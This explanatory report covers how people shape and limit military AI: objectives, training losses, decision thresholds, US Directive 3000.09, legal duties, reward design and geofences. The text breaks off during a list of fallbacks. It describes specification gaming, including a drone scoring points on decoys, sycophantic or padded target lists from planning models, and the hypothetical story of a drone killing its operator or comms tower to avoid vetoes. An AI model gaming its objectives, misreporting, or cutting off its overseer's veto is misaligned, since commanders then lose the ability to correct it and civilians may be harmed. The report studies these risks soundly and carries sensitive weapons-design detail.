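# Human control over goals and training data in military AI

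## Where people can control a military AI system

Military AI includes weapons that can find and attack targets with little or no human help. It also includes decision-support systems, which are software that finds, ranks or recommends targets and plans for people to act on. The idea predates the current interest in AI, but the scale is new. Israel's Harpy drone could detect and destroy enemy radar emitters from the early 1990s, and Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* describes it as arguably an autonomous weapon under today's US definition. Drones now carry out roughly 80 percent of strike missions on both sides of the war in Ukraine, according to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*, a 2026 paper from a Washington think tank, and software that recognises targets automatically is already routine there.

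By the time a person approves or rejects a strike, other people have already made many of the important decisions about the military AI system. Public debate tends to focus on that final approval. A hypothetical but ordinary case, a drone that searches an area for armoured vehicles and attacks them, shows where people make the earlier decisions.

### The requirement

Development of the drone begins with a document in which military staff say they want to find and destroy enemy armoured vehicles, by day or night, in open country, even when the enemy jams the radio link. This is the drone's objective, the thing people build it to achieve. Somebody must turn "armoured vehicles" into a list, decide whether self-propelled guns are on it, and work out how to keep armoured ambulances off it. "Open country" excludes towns, which narrows the problem space, the set of tasks, targets, places, times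 and conditions for which people build and approve the system. "Even when the enemy jams the radio link" is probably the most consequential phrase, because a drone that must work without a link must be able to finish an attack without an operator.

The US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), better known as Directive 3000.09, requires a weapon with autonomous functions to complete its engagements within a time and an area that match what its commander and operator intend. If it can't, it must break off the engagement or get further input from the operator. Its designers therefore need to build in limits on both time and area.

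### How the drone learns

Because engineers can't write down what a tank looks like from every angle, through smoke, or half under a net, the team collects thousands of images, and annotators mark and label the vehicles in them. The model is a mathematical function with millions of adjustable numbers, called weights. It takes in an image and puts out a score between 0 and 1 for each label. A second formula, the loss, measures how wrong the score was. A common choice is −log *p*, where *p* is the score the model gave to the correct label. The loss is about 0.1 when that score is 0.9 and rises to about 2.3 when it is 0.1. The training program works out how the loss would change if each weight moved slightly, then shifts every weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss. It repeats this millions of times.

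The drone's model identifies tanks by whatever pattern separated the labelled tanks from everything else in its training pictures. Nobody tells it that tanks have turrets. If most of the labelled tanks stood in open fields, the field may be part of the pattern. Ramos (2026), a former leader of a US Army Ranger platoon, writes in *We Shot the Wrong People* that computers compare arrays of pixels with learned statistical patterns and don't see a child or a rifle.

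Someone then has to choose a threshold, the score above which the drone treats an object as a target. With a lower threshold, the drone detects more tanks but also mistakes more tractors for tanks. People can read a score of 0.94 as a 94 percent chance that the object is a tank only if the engineers have checked that about 94 percent of objects with that score are tanks in the conditions where the drone will fly.

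To train software to search for a vehicle, rather than just recognise one, the team might use reinforcement learning, in which there are no correct answers to copy. The software tries actions in a simulator, and after each step a formula written by the engineers calculates a number called the reward. Training makes the actions that led to high rewards more likely. Formally, it looks for the policy (the rule that picks an action in each situation) with the highest expected value of *r*₀ + *γr*₁ + *γ*²*r*₂ + …, where each *r* is the reward at one step and *γ*, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less.

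People choose the reward figures, and their choice can commit them to decisions that nobody stated. Suppose the engineers also let the policy handle attacks, with 10 points for hitting a tank, minus 5 for hitting anything else, and zero for holding fire. If *p* is the chance that the object is a tank, attacking has a higher expected reward than holding fire whenever 10*p* − 5(1 − *p*) is above zero, which is whenever *p* is above one third. The team may never have agreed that a one-in-three chance was good enough. If the penalty were 1,000 points instead, the break-even chance would be about 99 percent.

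### From the test range to the strike

Testers try the trained drone first on images kept out of training, then in simulation and on a range. They choose which decoys, weather and farm machinery it will face. Directive 3000.09 calls for realistic tests against adversaries who adapt. This standard is hard to meet because a good result is weak evidence of how the drone will perform in conditions nobody tested.

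Officials then decide whether the drone may enter service, for which targets and in what surroundings. For most autonomous weapons, three senior officials must approve the weapon before formal development begins, and three must approve it before fielding. Lawyers also review it. This process does not ban autonomous weapons, though people sometimes think it does. According to Breaking Defense, Michael Horowitz, who ran the responsible Pentagon policy office when the revised directive came out in 2023, told reporters that the directive "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system".

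At launch, control passes to a commander, who chooses the search area and time window, checks what is known about civilians and friendly troops there, and may decide to use a different weapon. If the enemy is jamming the communications link, this may be the last decision any person makes about the attack. If the link works, an operator can follow the drone's position and video and call off the attack, provided the display shows clearly what the drone is about to do, early enough for the operator to react. Before the strike, either a person confirms the vehicle on the screen or the software proceeds without confirmation.

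Drone strikes in Ukraine still rely heavily on people. According to CSIS, hitting one target with one small piloted drone takes three to six people. They include the pilot, someone who monitors the sensors and electronic-warfare conditions, an engineer who prepares the payload, and a commander who decides whether to attack. CSIS gives this headcount as a reason to automate, but these people might also notice a mistake.

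Ramos describes a firefight in Afghanistan in August 2009 in which radio intercepts, his snipers and his machine-gun team all pointed to the same enemy position. He authorised fire, but the location was wrong, and two Rangers were wounded. Ramos concludes that a human should keep the lethal decision in close ground combat, though he grants that software flagging contradictions between his sources might have changed the outcome. The story seems to show that a person at the end of the chain can do little about an error that every earlier input shares. That is a narrower lesson than the one Ramos draws, and narrower than a sceptic's, who could read the story as evidence against relying on human judgment.

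### How the Pentagon would classify it

Directive 3000.09 sorts weapons by who selects the target, and the same airframe can fall into different classes.

- If an operator looks at the video, picks out one vehicle and sends the drone after it, the drone is a semi-autonomous weapon system. Such a weapon engages only individual targets or specific target groups that an operator has chosen. The drone can steer itself through the final dive, even with the link gone, and stay in this class.
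- If a commander sends the drone to attack whatever armoured vehicles it finds in a valley, it is an autonomous weapon system. After someone switches it on, such a weapon can choose its targets and attack them "without further intervention by an operator".
- If it does the same while an operator watches and can stop it in time, it is an operator-supervised autonomous weapon system. This is a subclass of the autonomous kind. Being able to veto a target is different from having selected it.

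Whether a commander has selected targets in the directive's sense depends on what counts as a "specific target group". A particular formation of enemy tanks counts, but a model of tank does not, so a commander who orders attacks on any tank of a given model in the valley has not selected targets, however exact the description. Just Security gives a less clear hypothetical case, in which a swarm of drones is launched at a tank formation that scouts saw 20 minutes earlier, but the tanks have since scattered to find cover. The directive doesn't settle whether the swarm may hunt for them one by one.

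Outside the Pentagon, people more often describe human control in terms of a decision-making loop. A human "in the loop" must act before the weapon can attack, which roughly matches the semi-autonomous class. A human "on the loop" supervises and can step in, which is closest to the operator-supervised class. Just Security gives the example of the Altius drones made by the US company Anduril. The company has marketed them as having an operator on the loop, but its chief executive said in 2023 that the operator makes the final call on each target, which puts the operator in the loop. The level of human control therefore depends as much on how a force uses a weapon as on what the weapon can do. For approval purposes, though, the directive treats a weapon with both modes as autonomous, so an army can't avoid senior review just by promising to keep a human in the loop.

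All three classes fall under the directive, but systems that are not weapon systems don't, which excludes most stand-alone decision support. Suppose a program at headquarters finds armoured vehicles in satellite pictures and passes a list to an officer, who sends the drone. The directive governs the drone, including any software on board that cues or ranks targets, but as usually read it doesn't govern the program at headquarters. CSIS argues that this is a mistake. In its view, the definition depends on selecting and engaging targets, and software directing many drones can do both, so it should count as a weapon system in its own right. The argument is strongest where nobody really examines the list before the drones fly. Gallego (2026), a US senator, kept the categories separate in a letter about the directive, asking how it would prevent friendly fire caused by autonomous weapons, by semi-autonomous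 weapons or by the recommendations of decision-support systems.

### What the law requires of an attack

The people who plan and order an attack have the same legal duties whatever the class of system. These duties come from Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, a 1977 treaty, and from customary law, which also binds states that are not party to the treaty, such as the United States.

Distinction means directing attacks only at combatants and military objectives, never at civilians or civilian objects. A model that recognises armoured vehicles helps apply this rule, but recognising a vehicle doesn't establish whether it is carrying wounded soldiers or whether its crew is trying to surrender.

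Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected civilian harm would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage. The drone's camera captures almost none of the information needed to judge this. The value of destroying one tank depends on the battle plan, which the commander knows but the drone cannot access. A commander can weigh harm against advantage before launch for a small area and a short time, but the estimate becomes outdated as people move.

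The rule on precautions in attack requires those in charge to do everything feasible to verify the target, to choose means and methods that limit civilian harm, and to cancel or suspend an attack once it becomes apparent that the attack would be unlawful. The duty to cancel is the hardest to fulfil when nobody can communicate with the drone.

### Three standards for human control

The treaty doesn't say how much a person must do at each stage. Governments have tried to fill the gap with short phrases.

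US Directive 3000.09 requires weapons to be designed so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It deliberately doesn't fix the level or require the judgment to come just before the strike. Just Security recounts that the United States said in 2016 that the right level varies with the circumstances. A Senate committee has since tried to make the phrase more specific. Its June 2026 draft of the annual defence bill, described in the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), would require human supervision, a way to intervene or terminate, and records of how the system selected its targets. These requirements would cover equipment in more detail than how carefully people have to think.

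British policy uses the phrase "context-appropriate human involvement" without specifying who judges the context, or whether involvement means approving each target or only setting the limits before launch. An article on The Cove, the Australian Army's professional-development site, quotes the fuller British wording, which describes this involvement as the means of achieving "meaningful human control", the phrase that campaigners prefer.

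In a joint statement at UN talks in September 2025, 42 states backed meaningful human control as a standard. Its supporters generally want people to understand a weapon, direct it and be able to stop it. "Control" is a stronger word than "judgment" or "involvement", but there is no agreed threshold for "meaningful". That leaves open how well an operator must understand a model whose own engineers can't fully explain its scores, and whether a person must approve every target or only control where and when the weapon is used.

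If a drone is sent into an empty valley for thirty minutes with no radio link, the phrases can lead to different conclusions. A US official could hold that the commander exercised appropriate judgment at launch. A British official could say that this much involvement was enough because no civilians were present. Many supporters of meaningful human control would object that nobody could stop the drone for half an hour. The Cove compares the US and British wordings with NATO's and describes them as closely related, with differences in procedure, training and auditing. That is fair as far as the law goes, but there seems to be a real disagreement over whether people must be able to stop an attack already under way.

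### Steering a system and correcting it

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), signed in June, defines two newer terms for abilities that are usually both called "control". Steerability is the ability "to shape the internal behavior of a system" so that it pursues a given set of objectives. Controllability is the ability to monitor a system's operation and outcomes and "take corrective action as needed".

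People steer the drone mostly through the requirement, the labels, the reward figures and the threshold. Operators can correct it from their screens, and engineers can correct it afterwards by studying what went wrong and retraining the model. Steering can work when correction fails, and the reverse. A drone that reliably goes after the right vehicles is well steered, but nobody can correct it in flight once the enemy jams its link. Another drone might abort whenever ordered but keep targeting tractors because its developers can't find what in the training images causes the error. Its operator would then have to catch the error every time to prevent an attack on a tractor.

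The memorandum, which also ordered an update of Directive 3000.09 within 90 days, requires both properties of all AI that US national security agencies adopt, including the program at headquarters as well as the drone. It doesn't specify how much of either property is enough.

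## How objectives are written into a system

People can fill in what a commander's order leaves out, but software can't do this reliably. Engineers therefore fill the gaps in advance, and each addition changes the order slightly.

A mission objective is the end that a commander assigns, such as protecting friendly aircraft from enemy air defences in one corridor between two and four in the morning. A squadron given this order would understand that it has succeeded if nobody shoots at the aircraft, even if every enemy radar is left intact.

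No sensor measures "danger to aircraft", so the team gives the drone's software a proxy, a measurable stand-in such as the number of air-defence radars destroyed. This proxy is sensible because many missile batteries can't aim well without a radar, but it differs from the commander's order. If radar crews switch off their radars out of fear, aircraft are in less danger, as the commander wanted, but the count stays at zero.

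Engineers then write the proxy as a formula. For software that only recognises radars, the formula is a loss calculated on labelled examples. For a drone that learns where to fly and when to fire, it is a reward, say 10 points for each radar destroyed and minus 1 for each missile fired. The drone may learn nothing from that reward alone, because a drone that starts out flying at random will almost never hit a radar. Engineers therefore add small, frequent rewards for signs of progress, such as pointing at the target. They call this reward shaping, and each added reward is based on a guess about how to do the job.

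The drone also must not do certain things, such as fire after four o'clock, no matter how many points they would earn. Engineers can write such a constraint as a penalty inside the reward, or as separate code that blocks the forbidden command. The choice matters because the points gained by breaking the constraint can outweigh a penalty. The last step is to choose the decision threshold.

### What a threshold of 0.99 means

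Let *p* be the probability that an object is a valid target, *F* the cost of a wrongful attack and *M* the cost of missing a valid target. An attack is wrongful with probability 1 − *p*, so its expected cost is (1 − *p*)*F*. Holding fire has an expected cost of *pM*. Attacking is the cheaper choice when (1 − *p*)*F* is less than *pM*, which rearranges to

*p* > *F*/(*F* + *M*)

The threshold depends only on the ratio of *F* to *M*. It is 99/100, or 0.99, when the ratio is 99 to 1, and 0.5 when the two are equal. The same rule gives the tank-hunting drone's break-even chance of one third, with *M* at 10 and *F* at 5.

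A ratio of 99 to 1 means that somebody regards one wrongful attack as being as bad as 99 missed targets. That number is a moral judgement about the people who might be in the wrong vehicle and a military judgement about what a missed target does next, so no dataset contains it. Missing a radar on a quiet night may do no harm, but missing the same radar an hour before thirty aircraft fly past could lead to the deaths of several crews. *M* can therefore change from one day to the next, and the commander is most likely to know when it has.

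This choice often falls to engineers, because the software won't run without a threshold and nobody senior has supplied one. An engineer may pick the value that produces the fewest errors in testing. That sets *F* equal to *M*, so a dead tractor driver counts the same as an escaped tank, even though the decision looks neutral and technical.

Even a well-chosen threshold doesn't replace the legal tests. Additional Protocol I requires attackers to treat a person as a civilian in case of doubt, but it doesn't define doubt as a percentage. The formula also has no term for bystanders. A radar on the roof of an apartment block can be a valid target with *p* equal to 1, but attacking it may still be disproportionate.

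The formula also falls short of the rule on precautions, because it compares only attacking and holding fire. Suppose *p* is 0.95 and the costs are 99 for wrongly attacking and 1 for wrongly holding fire. Attacking then has an expected cost of 4.95, and holding fire 0.95. A second pass that resolved the uncertainty and used fuel valued at 0.1 would have a lower expected cost than either, but the drone won't make one unless someone has included that option.

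### Objectives in words

A decision-support program at headquarters may run on a large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots. Its objective comes partly from training and partly from instructions in ordinary language, not from a reward table written for a particular battle.

The developer first trains the model to predict the next word in a very large body of text, using the same −log *p* loss that trains an image classifier, and then trains it on examples of good answers. Next, people compare pairs of answers and choose the better one, and a second model, the reward model, learns to give the preferred answer a higher score. In the usual formula, the probability that a person prefers answer A to answer B is 1/(1 + e^−(*r*A − *r*B)), where *r*A and *r*B are the answers' scores. If A scores 2 points higher than B, people should prefer it about 88 percent of the time. Reinforcement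 learning then shifts the language model towards high-scoring answers, usually with a penalty for moving too far from where it started. The developer's guidance to the people comparing answers is the closest thing to a commander's intent at this stage, though the answers they judge may be about everyday subjects such as recipes and taxes.

The military user adds the remaining objectives as standing written instructions. These might tell the model to recommend targets whose loss would delay the enemy's bridging units, and to leave out anything within 500 metres of a listed hospital. How the model handles a conflict between these instructions depends on its training, not on a weight that staff can see. Words such as "likely" replace an explicit threshold. Staff can ask the model for a percentage instead, but it needs the same checking as the drone's scores.

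The Pentagon wants to command fleets of drones in the same way. The Defense Innovation Unit's *DIU and DAWG Launch Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator Prize Challenge* (2026) announced a challenge offering up to $100 million for software that turns a commander's speech or text into actions by machines. Lieutenant General Frank Donovan, who directs the Pentagon's autonomous warfare group, asked for "plain language that expresses desired effects, constraints, timing, and priorities". According to Newsroom America's *Pentagon Advances Software to Let One Operator Command Mixed Drone Fleets* (2026), the Pentagon said on 19 November that it had advanced the programme and would publish the results when the challenge ends.

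Language models can also write the rewards that train other systems. *The End of Reward Engineering* (2026) argues for describing the desired behaviour in words and having a language model write the code. Its example is "The robots should work together efficiently without collisions", which it calls more expressive than any single-number function. That sentence is easier to write than a reward function, but the code must still return a number at each step, which requires a figure for how many seconds saved would offset one collision. Under this method the language model sets that figure, and the commander may never see it.

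*Hierarchical Reward Design from Language* (2026) prompts a model to act as a reward engineer and write code that matches a user's preferences, using only variables that exist in the simulated environment, which creates another limit. If a simulator contains no ambulances, the reward can't reflect a commander's wish to spare them, however clearly the commander states it. The prompt does require each component of the reward separately, so a person can at least inspect them.

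### Scoring well and failing the mission

Specification gaming means scoring well on the objective as written while defeating its purpose. Researchers also call it reward hacking, especially when it arises in training. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a civilian drone that earns points for providing users with a signal and hovers near them while its battery runs dangerously low. The book follows a 2022 definition by Skalse and colleagues, under which a reward is hackable if optimising it can lead to less of what people wanted. It adds that most practical rewards are hackable to some degree.

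The radar-hunting drone has this problem. These invented figures use the reward above, 10 points per radar destroyed and minus 1 per missile.

| What the drone does | Points | Is the corridor safe? |
|---|---|---|
| Destroys the two radars that cover the corridor, using two missiles | 18 | Yes |
| Circles nearby, so both crews keep their radars off | 0 | Yes, while it stays |
| Ignores the corridor and destroys three poorly defended radars elsewhere, using three missiles | 27 | No |
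| Destroys five cheap decoys that the simulator counts as radars, using five missiles | 45 | No |

Training favours the decoys because 45 is the highest score in the table, so nothing has malfunctioned. The engineers could award points only for destroying genuine radars that cover the corridor, and the first row would then score highest. But the drone would still earn nothing for keeping the radars quiet, so it would learn to fire even when waiting would have been enough. If the enemy repaired a radar, the drone could also earn another 9 points by destroying it again, so the scoring would reward leaving the repair crew alone until they finished.

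Language models can game their instructions during use, when no reward is being calculated. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) tests for this in eight settings, three of which involve coding, and treats it as a separate problem from reward hacking in training, though often a result of it. If staff ask a planning model for twenty targets by six in the morning and the evidence supports only twelve, the model can meet the request as written by padding the list. The paper also counts sycophancy, telling users what they want to hear, as a well-documented form of gaming. A commander who already favours a plan would find this hard to notice.

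### The AlphaDogfight Trials

The best-documented military case of a reward producing surprising tactics comes from an August 2020 contest organized by DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency. Eight teams built AI agents for simulated dogfights between two F-16s. *AlphaDogfight Trials* (DeMay, White and colleagues, 2022) is an account of the contest from the laboratory that ran it. Heron Systems, a small Maryland company, defeated Lockheed Martin in the final. Its agent then beat a graduate of the Air Force's F-16 weapons instructor course, call sign Banger, 5 to 0.

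*Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Air Combat at DARPA's AlphaDogfight Trials*, by Lockheed's team (Pope, Ide and colleagues, 2021), describes the scoring. An aircraft did damage whenever its opponent was between 500 and 3,000 feet away and inside a two-degree cone projecting from its nose. The simulator fired no bullets. Damage per second was (3,000 − *d*)/2,500, where *d* is the distance in feet, so it was 0.4 at 2,000 feet and 1 at 500 feet. The direction of attack did not affect the score. An aircraft lost when its health reached zero, either through damage or by dropping below 1,000 feet.

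Few random flights produce any damage, so Lockheed's engineers shaped the reward with help from pilots. They trained three separate policies and a fourth that switched between them:

- The "control zone" policy earned points for sitting behind the opponent's tail and pointing at it, which is what instructors teach. It also lost points for getting too close while pursuing from behind.
- The two "shooter" policies earned points for pointing at the opponent from any side. The engineers dropped the term for the opponent's tail and the penalty for getting too close. As a result, both policies learned to attack head-on.

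A former pilot and an Air Force officer watched a few recorded fights, and the team adjusted the rewards until the behaviour looked right. Small changes to the rewards may have mattered a good deal. The version that Lockheed entered had 134 more wins than losses over 300 test fights. A later version, whose switching policy used only the gun-related rewards, had 91 more wins than losses. One of the later version's component policies had also trained for longer, so the rewards were not the only difference between the two.

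Heron's agent also won with head-on gun attacks, and the Center for Public Integrity reported that it sometimes came within 100 feet of a collision. The US Navy flight-training manual *T-45A UJPT, ADV, & IUT ACMFP-01* prohibits human pilots from making head-on gun attacks and requires a 500-foot bubble around each aircraft. The distance rule protects people in exercises, but keeping that distance is also useful in combat, because a pilot who destroys an enemy at very close range may fly into the wreckage. The scoring that Pope and colleagues describe did not count damage from wreckage.

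It is debatable whether this was specification gaming. The agents did what the contest rewarded, and an air force might accept the collision risk for a cheap aircraft with nobody on board. But someone should decide that deliberately, and here the rule had no effect because the scoring never included it. DeMay and colleagues warn more generally that reward shaping tends to encourage behaviour that designers didn't intend, and they trained their own agents mostly with a sequence of gradually harder tasks instead.

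The 5–0 score is also weaker evidence about real combat than it seems. Heron's agent had perfect information about both aircraft, which never happens in actual operations (Aviation Today, 2020). DARPA's Justin Mock credited the agent with "superhuman aiming ability" but said the result applied only to one specific scenario (Breaking Defense, *AI Slays Top F-16 Pilot In DARPA Dogfight Simulation*, 2020). The follow-on programme moved to real aircraft, and in May 2024 the Air Force Secretary flew in an AI-piloted F-16 (Johns Hopkins APL).

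### Newer combat agents

More recent air-combat research puts more of the pilots' preferences into the reward. In *Coordinated Strategies in Realistic Air Combat by Hierarchical Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a kill earns more points the further behind the enemy the attacker is. The policy that manoeuvres for position loses 5 points if its aircraft crashes or is shot down and 0.1 for each shot it fires, so losing the aircraft is penalised as heavily as firing fifty shots. *Enhancing Aerial Combat Tactics through Hierarchical Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) sets the penalty for leaving the area so high that an agent that does so after destroying two opponents ends up with a negative score. These are value judgements of the same kind as *F* and *M*, although the papers present them as engineering settings.

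Researchers disagree about how much to specify in the reward. *Evolutionary Enhanced Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Cooperative Air Combat* (2026) gives 1,000 points for victory and deducts 1,000 for defeat, but adds rewards for pointing at the enemy and penalties tied to incoming missiles, because training on the outcome alone is often slow and unstable. *DRG-MAPPO* (2026) uses similar terms but deliberately gives no reward for cooperation, such as several aircraft attacking one target. To avoid what it calls "reward over-engineering", it leaves cooperation to emerge from other parts of the system. Using fewer terms gives agents fewer formulas to exploit but leaves more of their conduct unspecified.

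*Integrating Simulation and Machine Learning for Autonomous Aerial Combat Agents* (2026) turns what pilots call collective situational awareness into a formula. In a two-against-two fight, the friendly team scores higher when its aircraft point at the enemy and the enemy's point away, with a further term for a speed advantage. The designers add up the score over the whole team, which encourages teamwork but also means that one aircraft's good position can make up for the other's dangerous one. If each aircraft carried a pilot, a commander would want to know about this trade-off before training began.

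Planning tools for headquarters staff raise the same questions. *AGAMOTTO* (2026), which describes a system for generating and evaluating tactical plans, cites earlier work that built mission tasks into the reward and warns of the gap between simulation and reality. Even an exact reward can train the wrong behavior if the simulator gets the consequences wrong.

### The drone that "killed its operator"

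In May 2023 Colonel Tucker Hamilton, the US Air Force's chief of AI test and operations, told a London conference about a simulated drone hunting surface-to-air missile sites. A human had the final say on each strike and sometimes refused. He said the drone "got its points by killing that threat", so it killed the operator. DroneXL (2023) reported the story as fact. DailyAI quotes the next part of the story, in which the drone destroys the communication tower the operator used to restrain it.

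None of this happened, so the story is not evidence of how drones behave. Hamilton said he had misspoken and had been describing a thought experiment from outside the military. The correction, reproduced in Daily Kos' *AI Drone Operator Frags Its Commanding Officer*, quotes him as saying "We've never run that experiment" and states that the Air Force has not tested any weaponised AI in this way, real or simulated.

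The story is consistent as a puzzle about rewards, under certain assumptions. Suppose there are ten missile sites worth 10 points each and the operator vetoes three. A drone that obeys earns 70 points. If the drone is allowed to strike whenever it receives no veto, it can earn 100 by killing the operator first. A 50-point penalty for killing the operator reduces that score to 50, so obeying earns more, but the drone can still earn 100 by destroying the tower. It could learn to attack the operator or the tower in training only if the simulator included them as things it could hit. The drone's goal stays the same throughout the story, and a drone that changed its goal would be a different problem.

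A better fix is to award points only for strikes that the operator has explicitly approved, so that the drone gains nothing by cutting its link to the operator. But that drone is useless once the enemy jams its radio, and armies want autonomy largely because of jamming. Any army that lets a drone attack without a link has to accept that the operator's silence sometimes counts as permission, and must then protect the link by some means other than the reward.

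### Possible remedies

Hard constraints are the most direct remedy. In constrained reinforcement learning, training looks for the highest expected reward among policies whose expected number of violations, such as shots fired outside the corridor, stays below a set limit. A common method subtracts a penalty for each violation from the reward and raises that penalty automatically while the drone is over the limit, so engineers don't have to guess its size. *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld* (2026) tests constrained learning on an agent that cleans a small grid, a far simpler setting than a battlefield. Because the limit usually applies to an average over many missions, a policy can satisfy it and still commit a serious breach on one of them.

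Separate code that checks every command before the drone carries it out is stricter than a scoring penalty, because no number of points can outweigh it. It works best for simple limits such as a boundary or a closing time. It still depends on accurate inputs. For example, code that forbids firing near hospitals needs a correct list of hospitals and the drone's correct position, which jamming can corrupt. No one has a formula that such code could use to check for excessive civilian harm.

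Developers can also learn the reward from human preferences. Experienced pilots or targeting officers watch pairs of simulated missions and choose the better one, and a reward model learns from their choices. This can capture things that experts recognise but can't easily write down. Lockheed's team did an informal version of this when it adjusted rewards after watching fights. But raters can judge only what the recording shows, so they will approve an attack on a decoy that looks like a radar. The clips seldom include rare disasters, and a lawyer might rank the same missions differently from a pilot. The reward model can also learn to reward the wrong feature. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* gives the example of language models that produce long explanations because their reward model associates length with quality.

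Independent review of the reward takes comparatively little effort and would probably catch many flaws. A reviewer with a flight-training manual could have seen from the formula that it didn't penalize Lockheed's shooter policies for head-on attacks. Other flaws don't show in the formula. *Detecting Proxy Gaming in RL and LLM Alignment via Evaluator Stress Tests* (2025) lists six kinds of reward hacking, including exploiting bugs in the environment and interfering with the reward mechanism. Reviewers need the simulator's code and recordings of the highest-scoring missions to find such flaws.

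They also need a measure of success that training doesn't use. For the corridor, this could be how often the enemy fires on friendly aircraft. If the drone's reward rises but this figure doesn't improve, the reward is suspect. The check becomes less reliable once engineers use that figure to choose between versions, because it then becomes another proxy.

A language model has no single formula to read, so reviewers have to watch what it does. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025) does this with a benchmark that places language models in simulated military command and measures how often they choose civilian or dual-use targets. The White House memorandum tells agencies to prioritize research on steerability, but it doesn't specify who should check a reward or a set of written instructions before training or use. A technical reviewer can work out that a reward treats one wrongful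 attack as equal to two missed targets, but someone with command authority has to decide whether that is acceptable, preferably before training starts.

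## Limits on targets, places and conditions

A decision threshold that is reasonable over empty desert can be reckless over farmland at harvest time. Anyone who approves a threshold or a reward therefore relies on other decisions about where, when and against what the system will operate. These decisions define the system's problem space. A team might write the specification below for a group of ten tank-hunting drones. The values are invented.

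| Limit | Example | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Target profile | Tracked vehicle with a turret, scoring above 0.99 on both the video and the heat camera | Which side the tank is on |
| Area | A box 5 km by 8 km | Civilians who enter the box |
| Duration | 30 minutes | Anything that changes in minute five |
| Number of attacks | Two for the whole group | Whether those two are the right ones |
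| Weather and sensors | Visibility above 3 km, no snow, both cameras working | Smoke and dust from the fighting |
| Civilians | No settlement or busy road in the box | People the scouts missed |
| Outside the limits | Break off, fly to a set point and land | A drone that can't detect that it is outside |

The target profile is the sensor pattern or description that makes a drone treat something as a target, and it is usually less precise than the commander's order. Suppose the order is to destroy enemy tanks. The drones' cameras can detect tracks, a turret and a hot engine, but both armies may drive the same model of tank, as Russia and Ukraine do. The commander therefore has to limit the drones to an area where there should be no friendly tanks. If a friendly tank company enters that area by mistake, the profile won't stop the drones from attacking it.

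*Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2020), a joint study by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) and the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), sorts the available controls into three kinds. People can restrict the weapon itself by limiting its targets, operating time and operating area, and by requiring a way to shut it down. They can control its surroundings by using it only where there are no civilians, or by keeping civilians out with warnings and barriers. They can also supervise it and step in. One kind of control can partly replace another. If jamming will prevent supervision, for instance, the commander can choose a smaller or emptier area.

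### Why the size of the area matters

Suppose the box contains 0.5 civilian lookalikes per square kilometre, such as tractors and diggers. The drones search all 40 square kilometres and have a 1 percent chance of wrongly attacking each lookalike. The expected number of wrongful attacks is

0.5 × 40 × 0.01 = 0.2

Suppose a weapon has a 1 percent chance of wrongly attacking each of 20 objects in its area. The expected number of wrongful attacks is 0.2 per mission, or one for every five missions. If the errors are independent, the chance of at least one wrongful attack on a mission is 1 − 0.99²⁰, or about 18 percent. Doubling the area to take in 40 such objects doubles the expected number to 0.4, even though the model and its threshold haven't changed. A commander can therefore learn little about the risk of a mission from an error rate until someone fixes the area.

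The cap of two attacks barely affects these figures, because three errors in one mission would be very rare. The cap becomes valuable if the 1 percent estimate, which testers have to supply, is badly wrong. With an error rate of 50 percent and no cap, the expected number of wrongful attacks would be ten, enough to use up every drone.

The calculation also describes the box at a single moment. Over a longer mission, more vehicles drive in, and the drones may pass the same digger several times. Lookalikes also cluster, so even where the average is 0.5, one farm can have twelve machines in its yard.

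### Geofences, timers and caps

A geofence is a boundary stored as map coordinates. Software repeatedly compares the drone's position with the boundary and blocks any attack outside it. The software must also check the target's position, because a drone just inside the boundary can hit a vehicle beyond it. Both positions are estimates, and an error of one degree in the camera's direction shifts the estimated position of a vehicle two kilometres away by about 35 metres.

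Jamming makes position errors much larger. Without satellite navigation, a drone can estimate its position from its own acceleration and turns, but small errors add up. It can also match the ground below against stored images, which works poorly over snow or featureless fields. If the position could be off by 300 metres, a careful team will draw a boundary 300 metres inside the real one. That shrinks the box from 40 square kilometres to about 33, and a possible error of one kilometre shrinks it to 18. Spoofing, in which the enemy transmits false navigation signals, is harder to allow for, because the drone may calculate a precise position that is entirely wrong.

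A timer stops attacks after a set period, which protects against attacks based on old information. Someone walking at 5 kilometres an hour can get from the edge of this box to its middle in half an hour, so a commander who knew the box was empty at launch is much less sure by the end. But a timer doesn't respond to events, so if the tank crews surrender five minutes into a 30-minute period, the drones can still attack for another 25. A diving drone also can't pull up past some point, so engineers must set the last moment for starting an attack before the deadline.

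Capping the number of attacks is simple for one drone but harder for a group, which needs a shared count. Under jamming, each drone may register only its own attack, so ten drones with a cap of two could carry out ten attacks. The reliable fix is to put warheads on only two of them, but the commander then loses most of the group's firepower even without jamming.

### Detecting unfamiliar conditions

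Some weather and sensor limits are easy to check, such as height above ground or whether a camera works. It is much harder to check whether conditions resemble those in the training data. Engineers call a difference a distribution shift and try to catch it with out-of-distribution detection.

One common method uses the numbers that the model calculates internally for each image. Engineers record the average and spread of these numbers across the training images. In flight, software measures how far each new image's numbers are from that average, relative to the spread, and flags the image if the distance exceeds a cut-off. Another method runs several separately trained models and flags an image when their answers disagree.

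The cut-off involves a trade-off. If it flags 1 percent of ordinary images and the camera takes ten images a second, a 30-minute flight will produce 18,000 images and about 180 false alarms. Engineers can set the software to react only to several flags in a row, but the drone will then react later when it does fly into smoke.

A more basic weakness is that the detector measures resemblance to the training data, not whether the model's answer is right. It may fail to flag a good decoy, which is built to resemble the training data, or an armoured ambulance that looks very similar to the armoured carriers in the training images. It may also flag a tank with a new anti-drone cage on its roof even though the model has identified it correctly.

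### What to do when a check fails

The drone then needs a fallback, and none of the usual choices is safe everywhere:

- **Hold fire and keep searching.** This suits a brief patch of smoke, but it leaves a live warhead circling over an area that someone has just found reason to doubt.
- **Ask an operator.** This needs a working link and an operator who has time to look.
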